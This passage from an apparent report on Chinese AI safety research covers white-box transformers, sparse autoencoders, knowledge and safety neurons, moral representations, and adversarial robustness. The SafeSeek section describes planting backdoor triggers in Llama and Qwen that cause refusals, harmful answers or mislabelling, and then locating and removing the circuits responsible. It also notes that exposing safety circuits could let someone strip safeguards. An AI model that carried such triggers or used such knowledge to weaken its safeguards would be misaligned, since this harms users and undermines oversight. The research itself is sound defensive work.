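where D is a learned dictionary of patterns and η is the step size. The middle term improves the match with the dictionary. The last subtracts a constant, and σ then turns negative numbers into zero. If ηλ is 0.1 and the middle term is negligible, an entry of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.05 disappears.

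The network still has to learn its subspaces and dictionaries through ordinary training, for example on labelled images. The mathematics explains what a layer is supposed to do, but not what any particular subspace represents. The derivation also relies on approximations, so experiments are needed to check whether trained layers behave as intended. Yu and colleagues found that, on 1,000 ImageNet samples, activations became more compact and sparser through most layers. The effect was much weaker in an untrained network. These results support the theory, although the network's designers ran the test themselves.

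### Accuracy and scale

Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with ViT, the standard transformer for images, after training both on ImageNet.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% |

CRATE came close to ViT's accuracy at about 22 million parameters, but more than tripling its size added only half a point. In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attributed this to the sparsifying step, which had an eighth as many parameters as its counterpart in an ordinary transformer. Their version, CRATE-α, has a dictionary four times larger, a second dictionary for the output and a residual connection. Together these changes raised accuracy by eight points in a like-for-like test.

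The best CRATE-α reached 85.1 per cent, with extra training data and smaller image patches, which require more computation. At an ordinary patch size, the base model scored 81.2 per cent, against 84.0 for the ViT that Yang and colleagues used for comparison. The gap is now small, but the changes that narrowed it also make the sparsifying step resemble the ordinary component it replaced more closely, and may have loosened the model's connection to the original derivation.

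In language modeling, a 120-million-parameter CRATE-α model had a loss of 3.14, compared with 2.85 for a GPT-2 model of similar size. The CRATE-α figure comes from an unfinished run, so the final gap might be smaller. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and this test is much too small to show whether the design could compete with current language models.

Later work has simplified the design. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) keeps only the attention step, and *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) applies a similar idea to learning from unlabelled images. Other white-box designs are also hard to scale. *Scaling Probabilistic Transformer via Efficient Cross-Scale Hyperparameter Transfer* (2026) explains that the usual methods for choosing settings as a model grows would break the probability rules that make its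 network interpretable.

CRATE's activations do seem easier to read in one respect. Yang and colleagues used them to outline objects in photographs, a task the models weren't trained for. On a scale from 0 to 100, the large CRATE-α scored 1.4 and a smaller ordinary ViT scored 0.4. Both scores are very low, though, and outlining objects is very different from detecting deception.

White-box design would help safety most if it let developers find and control harmful knowledge inside a model. But knowing that a layer compresses its inputs doesn't tell developers whether the model has learned how to make a weapon. The method also can't turn an existing transformer into a white box, so developers would have to train a new model with this architecture.

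### Third-generation AI

Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang of Tsinghua set out a broader programme in a 2020 article on "third-generation" AI. They describe the first generation as relying on facts and rules that people wrote down, which made it easy to explain but bad at handling messy inputs such as photographs. The second generation learns from data and handles such inputs well, but it is opaque and easy to fool. The third would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power.

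Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to combine written symbols with learned activations, and propose using both. One keeps the symbols and activations separate but passes information between them. The other converts facts into lists of numbers that a neural network can process directly.

Suppose stickers on a stop sign make a vision network misclassify it as a speed limit sign. A rule that stop signs have eight sides could expose the mistake, provided a separate detector still recognised the shape. If the proposal is right, systems with explicit knowledge should be harder to fool and need fewer examples. Researchers can test this for particular systems, but the agenda is too broad for any single experiment to confirm or refute. It clearly fits official priorities, since NSFC's plan for explainable AI also aims to combine learning with rules.

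The approach could make a large model safer where people can state the rule precisely. For example, a separate program can stop an AI agent from making a payment above a fixed limit, whatever reasons the agent gives. A complete rule against manipulation or bad advice is much harder to write. An attacker may also be able to fool the component that decides whether a rule applies.

### Brain-inspired research

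China's 2017 national AI plan named brain-inspired AI as a path towards general AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 850 papers from 2018 to 2022 by scientists in China on subjects that might lead to general AI. Peking University contributed the most, with 153, followed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation with 152. Five of the ten researchers CSET highlighted for their output, including Zeng Yi, work at the institute.

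CSET's count overstates the amount of research on the brain itself, because it includes work that imitates human abilities without copying any biological process. CSET also selected the papers by hand to test whether Chinese claims about general AI were serious. The count is good evidence of sustained interest, but it doesn't show that the ideas work better than ordinary networks.

The institute's researchers work on subjects including brain models, memory and spiking neural networks. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time and sends a signal, or fires, only when the total crosses a threshold. For example, if a neuron has a threshold of 1, keeps half of its total from one step to the next and receives 0.6 at each step, its total goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so it fires at the third step and then resets. Neurons that rarely fire can save energy on suitable chips.

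The institute applied this idea to language models in SpikingBrain, which it released in 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The main aim was to process long texts efficiently. Spikes don't make a model's reasoning easier to follow, so a spiking model could be just as opaque as a transformer.

The more direct route to safety is to copy the mechanisms behind concern for others. CSET's categories include empathy, moral reasoning and the ability to infer what someone else believes. Zeng's group has built small simulated agents that have a form of empathy and give up some of their own reward to help another agent. This empathy is an example of the "internal mechanism" that the Beijing Key Laboratory wants to combine with external supervision. In a simulation, the researchers can define distress and check whether the agent relieves it. A large language model would have to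 recognise people's interests in open-ended situations, and it might learn to express concern without acting on it.

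## How do Chinese groups study the internals of language models?

In most Chinese research on the internals of language models, researchers take a trained model, look for the parts that produce some behaviour, and then try to change them. They usually choose open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Unlike white-box design, this approach works on models that people already use. Researchers also use it to look for the intermediate steps that interaction theory leaves out.

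OpenMOSS, a team led by Qiu Xipeng at Fudan University in Shanghai, builds many of the basic tools. Researchers at Peking University and Zhejiang University have studied where models store facts. Groups at Tsinghua and elsewhere look for the parts that make a model refuse harmful requests.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers from layer to layer. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its output to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and in Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 numbers. Most of them respond to many unrelated things, so researchers can't interpret them directly.

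The usual explanation is superposition. A model needs far more features than it has numbers, so it stores each feature as a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of all the numbers. Thousands of directions can share the space with little confusion as long as only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions in four steps:

1. It encodes the activation x as a much longer list of candidate features, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero.
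2. It keeps the K largest entries of f and sets the others to zero.
3. It reconstructs the activation from the entries it kept, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.
4. During training, it adjusts its weights and constants to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

Older versions skip the second step and add a penalty, λ Σ fᵢ, to the error. The penalty pushes weak features towards zero but also makes the strong ones smaller than they should be.

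For example, an activation x = (1.2, 1.7) might be encoded using three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and no constants, f = (1.2, 1.7, 2.08). Keeping only the largest entry gives x̂ = 2.08 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.25, 1.66), with a squared error of about 0.004. Keeping only the second entry would give an error of 1.44.

Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which features it should learn. They name each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so its label is an interpretation that may be wrong.

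### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 32 layers has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. For each layer, the researchers trained three autoencoders, one each on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. They also trained a transcoder, a variant that predicts the MLP's output from its input and can therefore stand in for the MLP's calculation. They trained all four in two sizes, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, for a total of 256 across the model.

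The team published all 256, so groups with little computing power can use them to study the model without having to train their own. Google DeepMind had already released a comparable set for its Gemma models.

The Llama Scope autoencoders use about 50 features for each token, while older autoencoders needed around 150 to reconstruct the activations equally well. When the researchers fixed the number at 50 from the start, some features stayed unused until halfway through training, so they lowered it gradually from 4,096 over the first tenth of the run. After training, they replaced the fixed number with a threshold, so a token can have more or fewer than 50 active features, and a feature is no longer dropped just because others are stronger.

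To find out how many features people could understand, He and colleagues sampled 768 at random, half of them from older autoencoders. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the 20 passages that activated each feature most, described the pattern and scored its clarity from 1 to 5. The researchers checked some of the features by hand and found no discernible pattern in about 10 per cent. Some of the other 90 per cent may still have been unclear, because a score of 2 required only a broad theme. The test also left out weaker activations, where GPT-4o's description may not fit.

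Reconstruction error is a more serious problem. When the team replaced the activations at one middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's loss rose by 0.162, so its probability for the correct next token typically fell by about 15 per cent. In the version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions, the loss rose by only 0.090, though He and colleagues suggest that chat may simply be less sensitive to such errors. For safety work, what the reconstruction leaves out matters more than the size of the error. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct common text, so its dictionary could lack a feature that matters only in rare situations, such as a hidden trigger.

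The list of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. He et al. examined a cluster of features about wars, pandemics and other threats to humanity. The larger dictionary had a feature for Brexit alone, while the closest match in the smaller one covered historical movements in general. The researchers take this as evidence that enlarging a dictionary reveals new features. It also means that researchers must decide how finely to divide a model's features before they can produce a complete list.

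### Do different models learn the same features?

Findings about one model are more useful if they also apply to others. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) from the OpenMOSS team compared Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention layers and instead updates a running summary of the text. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after each layer of both models. They then ran the models on a million tokens and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely.

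They repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model trained from a different random start, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

| What changed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Architecture (Pythia to Mamba) | 0.74 |
| Random start of the language model | 0.76 |
| Random start of the autoencoders only | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than retraining the same kind of model did. Individual neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity, which supports the interaction theorists' point that neurons don't transfer between networks. Matching features tended to appear at the same relative depth.

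These figures probably overstate how much unrelated models have in common. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. The procedure also chose the best match from about 590,000 Mamba features, which favours high correlations.

The figure of 0.81 means that two teams could train autoencoders on identical activations and get noticeably different dictionaries. Across models, the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to single words, punctuation marks or digits. Features for more abstract themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when they seemed to mean the same thing. A feature for deception would presumably be abstract, so researchers should check that it reappears in a second dictionary before they rely on it.

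Wang and colleagues also compared how Mamba and transformers complete a repeated phrase. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, both tend to predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. Mamba's circuit for this is much like a transformer's, but it often stores information about a token one position late, so a tool built for the transformer's circuit would check the wrong position.

### Taking attention apart

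Sparse autoencoders show what a model represents at one token, but not how attention heads move information there from other tokens. A few heads have a clear function, such as the copying in the Harry Potter example, but for more than 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2, researchers failed to find an interpretation. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, suspected that superposition affects attention too, so that one head can have several functions and several heads can share one function.

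Their solution, Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with many more heads that each do much less. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replace the 32 original ones, and only 128 are active for any token. They learn to reproduce the original layer's output. Each small head can write in only one direction, so a single number describes its activity at token i:

zᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over token i and all earlier tokens j,

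where vⱼ is what the head reads from token j and Aᵢⱼ is how much attention it pays to it. Researchers can therefore see which earlier words made the head active.

When a language model is given "36+62=", three attention heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and a third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, so no single head represents it. Another three heads do the same for 62.

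About a quarter of Lorsa's small heads combined parts of several original heads, which supports the idea of superposition in attention. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, a language model found Lorsa's heads easier to interpret than autoencoder features in six cases, harder in three and not clearly different in 15. In the version published at the ICLR conference, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also reported heads that copy patterns of characters rather than whole tokens.

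Lorsa simplifies the information an attention head moves more than it simplifies how the head determines which tokens to attend to. Reconstructions became much worse when the researchers simplified the part that determines this, so they left it at its original size and shared it among groups of heads. Lorsa also has eight times as many parameters as the layer it explains.

The team has since combined Lorsa with transcoders to cover both the attention and the MLP in every layer. This extends Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces only the MLPs with more interpretable parts and draws a graph of how they produce an answer. According to *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, on the tool-hosting website Neuronpedia, users can now generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention. The graphs also list which features made a head attend to a particular word, which addresses the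 gap Lorsa left. But the graphs describe the replacement model, which only approximates Qwen, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters is tiny by the standards of late 2026.

### Features during training

OpenMOSS has also tracked features through training with a crosscoder, an autoencoder that reads activations from several saved versions of a model and describes them with one shared dictionary of features. Each feature has a separate direction for each version. If that direction has almost no length in an early version but is much longer in a later one, the model learned the feature in between. The team applied this method to Pythia models in 2025 and found that most features began to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones appeared later.

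*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used a similar method on Pythia and found comparable results. Features from early in training often responded to particular tokens, and later ones to grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This change continued after the model's accuracy stopped improving, much as neurons can keep condensing after a network has fitted its data.

A crosscoder has reconstruction errors too, and they are larger when the versions are far apart in training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, the loss usually rose by less than 0.2, but it rose by about 0.35 for the versions furthest apart. A feature that seems to appear suddenly may have existed earlier in a form the shared dictionary couldn't represent.

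### Where does a model store a fact?

Chinese researchers were studying individual neurons before sparse autoencoders became common. Neuron j of an MLP has a key kⱼ, which determines what it responds to, and a value vⱼ, which it adds to the residual stream. Leaving out constants, the output is

Σ σ(x·kⱼ) vⱼ, summed over all the neurons.

The formula resembles a memory lookup. If the key matches "the capital of Ireland", the value could raise the score for "Dublin".

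Dai Damai and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft, tested this idea on BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. They raised one neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value a, and added up the effect on P, the probability of the correct answer:

Attribution = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα,

where P′ is the rate at which P changes with the activation. To exclude neurons that merely respond to the wording, they asked about each fact in several ways and kept the neurons that scored highly for most versions. About four "knowledge neurons" per fact remained.

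Turning these neurons off lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activity raised it by about 31 per cent. The researchers also tried to edit facts by subtracting the old answer from the neurons' values and adding the new one. BERT then gave the new answer in about a third of cases, so the neurons helped it recall a fact but seldom determined its answer on their own.

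Causal tracing, a later American method, is applied to whole layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, explains it with the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a good model continues with "Seattle". Researchers add random noise to the words "Space Needle", which obscures what the sentence is about. They then restore the original activations one at a time and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. MLPs matter most while the model processes the name, and attention at the end of the sentence. The model seems to retrieve the fact early and later move it to the end of the sentence.

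Yao Yunzhi and colleagues at Zhejiang University combined these parts into knowledge circuits. They treated GPT-2 as a network of attention heads and MLPs and removed each connection that made little difference to a given kind of fact. Circuits with less than a tenth of the connections kept more than 70 per cent of the model's performance. Some heads carry the relation, such as "capital of", while others move the answer to the final position. The circuits also help explain some errors, because they show that a model may have retrieved the correct information but then moved the wrong word to the final position.

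Such circuits can still be incomplete. If either of two heads can supply the answer, removing one has no effect, so a search may discard it. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat this as an OR gate and distinguish it from an AND gate, where both heads are necessary. Removing parts from a normal run reveals AND gates, so the team, led from Xi'an Jiaotong University, combines this test with restoring parts in a damaged run, which reveals OR gates because either head is enough to bring the answer back.

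Even a complete circuit may not show where to edit. In 2023 Hase and colleagues in the United States found that a layer's score in causal tracing barely predicted how well an edit to that layer would work. An edit can succeed by overriding the stored fact at some later point, so a successful edit is weak evidence that researchers have found where the model stores it.

Models also often fail to draw conclusions from edited facts. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may not say that it is in France. Editing is useful for correcting a single answer but much less reliable for removing a body of dangerous knowledge, which may be stored in many places and which the model may be able to infer from other facts.

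### From explaining models to improving them

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers, argues that interpretability research should move beyond what it calls "an observational science". It organises the papers into a sequence of locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, steering them, and so improving the model. Its main contributors work at the University of Hong Kong and Fudan, with co-authors in Germany, Britain and the United States.

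Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to steer a model. Researchers can scale or replace an activation, retrain only the weights they have located, or add a direction to the activations that pushes the model towards a certain style or behaviour. The survey lists eight uses for these methods. Three concern alignment (safety, fairness and the model's persona), and the other five are handling several languages, managing knowledge, reasoning, more efficient training and faster operation. Many of the papers it covers are Western, so the emphasis on uses isn't purely Chinese, but it matches NSFC's preference for theory that leads to better models.

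This approach has a practical advantage, because researchers can test an explanation by using it to try to improve a model. But it also encourages them to stop once the scores go up, even though a new training method may work for reasons that have little to do with the part of the model it was supposed to target.

Many studies pick out the neurons or features that are most active during a task. This takes little computation but can mislead, because a later layer may cancel their effect. In the survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend this method only as a first screening. They call intervention the gold standard for identifying causes, meaning that researchers change one part of the model, hold everything else constant and measure the effect on the output.

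### Safety neurons

Chen Jianhui and colleagues at Tsinghua used both steps to look for neurons that make a model safe. They ran a model on the same text before and after safety training, and ranked its MLP neurons by how much their activations differed. Then they had the version without safety training write answers while they copied in the safety-trained version's activations for the highest-ranked neurons. Copying the activations of about 5 per cent of the neurons produced roughly 90 per cent of the improvement in safety. This worked with the same neurons on several sets of harmful requests, and the neurons' activations also helped predict whether an answer would be harmful before the model wrote it.

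This is good evidence that the neurons affect safety, because the researchers changed them and measured the result. It is less useful as an explanation, because it doesn't show what each neuron contributes and there are too many to examine one by one. Llama 2, one of the models they tested, has about 350,000 MLP neurons in its 7-billion-parameter version, so 5 per cent is more than 17,000.

The Tsinghua team also found that safety and helpfulness depend on heavily overlapping sets of neurons but require different activations of them. This could explain why training a model to be more helpful often makes it less safe.

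### SafeSeek

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for whole circuits instead of ranking parts separately. The paper comes from the University of Science and Technology of China and the education company Squirrel AI, with an institute of CASIC, a state-owned missile and aerospace company, and with partners in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

SafeSeek gives each neuron or attention head u an adjustable switch, mᵤ, between 0 and 1. The researchers then train the switches, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise

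D(original ‖ switched) + λ Σ mᵤ.

Here D measures how much the switched network's output probabilities differ from the original's, and the second term rewards switching parts off. When the network runs, the method rounds every switch to 0 or 1. Rounding has no useful slope for training, so the method calculates the updates as if the switches had not been rounded.

Yu and colleagues tested this by planting three kinds of backdoor, or hidden trigger, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. One made the model refuse ordinary requests, another made it answer harmful ones, and the third made it mislabel news articles written in a poetic style. They then trained two sets of switches together, one for the backdoor circuit and one for a clean network that ignores the trigger, with a penalty for any overlap. The table gives results on data they hadn't used to find the circuits.

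| Backdoor | Model | Neurons removed | Attacks that worked before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama | 0.42% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Refusal | Qwen | 0.18% | 99.6% | 5.5% |
| Harmful answers | Llama | 0.13% | 96.1% | 5.5% |
| Harmful answers | Qwen | 0.13% | 89.5% | 6.3% |
| Wrong labels | Llama | 0.14% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Wrong labels | Qwen | 0.08% | 100% | 6.6% |

The models' scores on the MMLU test fell by at most 3.3 points. The paper's abstract features the best result, which is in the first row. But when the trigger was a writing style, nearly a third of the attacks on Llama still worked.

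SafeSeek's main limitation as a defence is that the defender must already know the trigger, because training the switches requires examples that contain it. Someone inspecting a suspicious model wouldn't have those examples, so the method is better suited to removing a backdoor after someone has discovered it.

The measured size of the circuit also depends on whether the test is to stop the backdoor or to reproduce its behaviour. Removing 0.42 per cent of Llama's neurons stopped the refusal backdoor, but a circuit that could produce the backdoor's behaviour alone needed about 1.7 per cent. For Qwen, the figures were 0.18 and 6.8 per cent. Removing a few of the neurons a backdoor needs can be enough to stop it, so the smaller figures don't measure how much of the model takes part in the backdoor.

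The circuit is also not unique. In Llama, the researchers could remove most of the refusal backdoor by switching off neurons alone, attention heads alone, or a mixture of both. Each choice gave a different circuit, and since all of them affect the behaviour, none is its only cause.

### Protecting safe behaviour

Yu and colleagues also used SafeSeek to find the circuit, or set of parts, that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In Llama, this circuit contained about 3 per cent of the attention heads and 0.8 per cent of the neurons. They then trained the model to be more helpful while leaving the circuit unchanged. Before training, the model gave harmless answers to 95.0 per cent of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Ordinary training reduced this to 89.3 per cent, but with the circuit protected it fell only to about 94 per cent. Altering such circuits can also weaken a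 model's safeguards, so publishing where they are in open-weight models carries a risk.

SafeSeek concludes that safety circuits are separate from the parts responsible for general ability. This seems to conflict with the Tsinghua team's finding that safety and helpfulness share many neurons. But the two teams measured different things, and a model can do mathematics well without being helpful in conversation. SafeSeek also penalises overlap when it searches for circuits, so some of the separation comes from the method.

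The evidence that the safety circuit can refuse requests on its own is weak. When the researchers ran only that circuit in Llama, no harmful request succeeded. A network that writes nonsense would get the same score, because nonsense isn't harmful. In one of their control experiments with backdoors, successful attacks also fell to zero, because the model had stopped working and could no longer solve any mathematics problems.

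A Tsinghua and Alibaba team uses internal analysis to decide where in a model to apply safety training. Models usually refuse harmful requests more reliably in English than in languages with less training data. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues found middle layers where the activations depend mainly on a sentence's meaning and much less on its language. They propose aligning the model at those layers, so that what it learns about a request in one language applies to the same request in another. This requires knowing only roughly where the model represents meaning, so it is less vulnerable to errors in identifying single neurons.

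### Are language models morally indifferent?

In *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, Li, Teng and Wang (2026) of Shanghai AI Laboratory argue that language models give acceptable answers to moral questions without representing moral differences internally. The study starts from prototype theory, a psychological account in which people organise a category around typical examples. For instance, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and stealing from a friend is a more typical betrayal than forgetting a birthday.

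Li and colleagues built about 251,000 "moral vectors" from Social-Chemistry-101, a collection of people's judgements about everyday behaviour, and compared them with the activations of 23 language models. The models didn't separate opposed moral categories, such as care and harm, or reflect how typical an example was. Larger models, models with a different architecture and models with alignment training did no better.

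The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder on Qwen3-8B to find features for single moral concepts, and adjusted the relations between these features to match the human judgements. The altered model won 75 per cent of pairwise comparisons on Flames, a set of adversarial questions about values. This is encouraging, but a win rate measures only which of two answers is better, and both could be harmful or both harmless. Flames was separate from the training data, but two of the researchers, Teng and Wang, had helped to create it.

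Other research contradicts the claim that models don't represent moral distinctions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models had learned clearly separable directions for different moral concerns before any alignment training. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained six simple detectors on activations, each for a moral concern such as care, fairness or loyalty. The detectors' six directions were related but didn't merge into a single "moral" direction.

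The disagreement may come from how each study measures a distinction. Suppose a model represents a kind act as (1, 10) and a cruel one as (−1, 10), where the first number stands for morality and the second for everything else, such as topic and grammar. A detector that uses the first number separates the acts perfectly, yet the two lists as a whole have a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The model would have the moral information, but that information would have little influence on which situations the model treats as alike. "Indifference" is too strong a word for that, although the weakness could still matter when someone describes a harmful act in unfamiliar terms.

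The team's next paper, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026), offers better evidence on this point. The team used the same 251,334 human judgements to train models in two ways. Standard alignment taught the models to give the right answers, while a new method changed only how their activations grouped moral concepts. Standard alignment improved explicit moral judgements more than the new method did, but it barely changed the internal grouping and made the models easier to attack. The new method made models of several sizes harder to attack across a range of tests and attack strategies.

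Both methods used the same data, so the difference must come from how the researchers trained the models. This supports working on a model's internals more strongly than the win rate on Flames does. It doesn't prove that the better grouping caused the resistance to attack, since the training may also have changed other things. Researchers could test this directly by restoring the old grouping in a trained model and checking whether the attacks start to work again.

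## What has Chinese work on robustness shown?

Robustness was the first safety-related field in which Chinese groups became known abroad, largely because it had public contests with clear results. In 2017 Google Brain invited entrants to submit programs that fool image classifiers and programs that resist being fooled. It then ran every attack against every defence. A Tsinghua team that included Dong Yinpeng and Zhu Jun came first in all three parts of the contest, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The defence part had 107 entries.

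The organisers called robustness to such attacks an important part of AI safety, so Tsinghua was known for work on a safety topic well before most Chinese groups took up alignment. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), the report on a later contest, had contributors from Alibaba, Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong and a Chinese military university, and from Canada and South Korea.

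### Adversarial examples and why they transfer

An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ that fools a classifier. Researchers usually limit the change δ by requiring ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no number in the image changes by more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. The 2017 contest used limits from 4 to 16 steps.

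Attackers often can't inspect the model they want to fool, but an image altered to fool one classifier often fools another, because classifiers trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) explained why attacks that altered an image over many steps were poor at fooling other models. They overfitted the image to the model used to create it. The Tsinghua method smoothed the search by using the directions of earlier steps to choose each new one. Between classifiers with no special defence, its images transferred about twice as often as those from the earlier multi-step attacks.

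Keeping a model's parameters private therefore protects it only partially. New research still often starts from the method, as in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025).

### The winning defence and its worst case

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes Tsinghua's winning defence, which tried to clean an image before classifying it. The team took 20,000 photographs, altered them with several attacks, and trained a second network to estimate each disturbance and subtract it. They trained this network to make the cleaned image produce similar activations in the classifier to the original, rather than to match the original pixel by pixel.

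The defence classified 95.3 per cent of images correctly on average across the attacks, but only 11.8 per cent under the attack that worked best against it. The entry with the best worst-case result, 53.6 per cent, finished 24th because the contest ranked entries by their averages. The worst case matters more for security because a real attacker will use whatever works. Kurakin and colleagues also warned that defences that clean images fail when the attacker knows about the cleaner.

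### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. If w stands for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, the aim is

min over w of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y) ].

The inner part finds the most harmful change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the harm. Suppose a classifier computes 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "cat" if the result is positive. An input scores 0.2, and each of its values can change by at most 0.1. The most harmful change lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.3 to −0.1. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the altered input's score back above zero.

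In a deep network, developers can't find the most harmful change exactly, so they approximate it with a short search. With a ten-step search, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. The result also depends on the limit they set on changes, so a network trained to resist small changes everywhere may still fail when someone changes the background a lot.

Another problem is that resistance to attack may keep improving on the training images while it gets worse on new ones. Wang Yisen of Peking University and his colleagues proposed a remedy in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). They disturb the weights as well as the images:

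min over w of max over v of the average of [ max over δ of L(w + v; x + δ, y) ],

where v is a small change to the weights that raises the loss. The network has to find weights that still work after this disturbance, which discourages it from fitting each training image too precisely.

Later research supports the idea but suggests applying it more selectively. According to *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), disturbing the weights for low-loss examples is enough to prevent the overfitting, and disturbing them for high-loss examples may not help. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) tests a similar method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 200 passes through the data, the network gave the correct class of its training images an average probability of only about 0.4, so the method strongly limited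 overfitting.

Wang Liwei's group, also at Peking University, argued earlier that extra images improve robustness even without labels. This makes sense because developers can check whether a small change to an image alters a model's answer without knowing whether the answer is right.

Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, since a network that ignores small changes may ignore useful details too. In *Generalist++* (2025), Wang, Mo and colleagues at Peking University proposed a new training framework to address this trade-off.

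### How a network of distances gives a guarantee

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because a better search may find a harmful change to the input that the training missed. Certified robustness instead uses a proof that no change within a set limit can alter the network's answer. For ordinary networks, such proofs are usually slow to compute or too conservative to be useful.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, designed a network that makes the proof easy. The work came mainly from Wang Liwei's group, with funding from the state, the Beijing Academy of AI and Baidu. Each neuron measures how far its input is from a stored pattern w:

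u(x) = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b, taking the largest difference over all the inputs i.

For example, if x = (0.5, 0.2), w = (0.1, 0.3) and b = 0, the differences are 0.4 and 0.1, so the output is 0.4. If each input changes by at most 0.05, each difference also changes by at most 0.05, so the output stays between 0.35 and 0.45. The same holds for every layer, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that none of its outputs can change by more than the largest change to any of its inputs.

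Suppose the network scores "cat" 0.3 higher than its second choice, "lorry". If every number in the image changes by less than 0.15, the score for "cat" falls by less than 0.15 and every other score rises by less than 0.15, so "cat" stays ahead. The top choice is always guaranteed to hold for changes smaller than half the gap between the top two scores, and computing this limit takes a single run of the network.

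Ordinary neurons don't have this property. For example, the output of the classifier 2x₁ − x₂ can change by three times as much as its inputs. Ten layers with the same factor would give a bound of about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times the change to the input, which is too loose to certify robustness.

### Accuracy and the cost of the guarantee

The new networks were hard to train because only the largest difference affects a neuron's output, so most of its weights get no signal about how to improve. The researchers began training with a smoother measure of distance and gradually moved towards the strict one. The guarantee did not hold under the smoother measure, since outputs could change up to 568 times as much as inputs, and large margins gave little assurance of robustness. By the end of training, only 1.62 per cent of training images had reached the intended margin.

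*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) kept the design but changed the loss. The new loss mainly rewards correct answers early in training, then focuses on widening the margins of images the network already classifies correctly. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under a standard attack | Certified |
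|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier certified method | 46.3% | 35.7% | 33.4% |
| Distance network, first version | 56.8% | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| First version with a small ordinary network on top | 50.8% | 37.1% | 35.4% |
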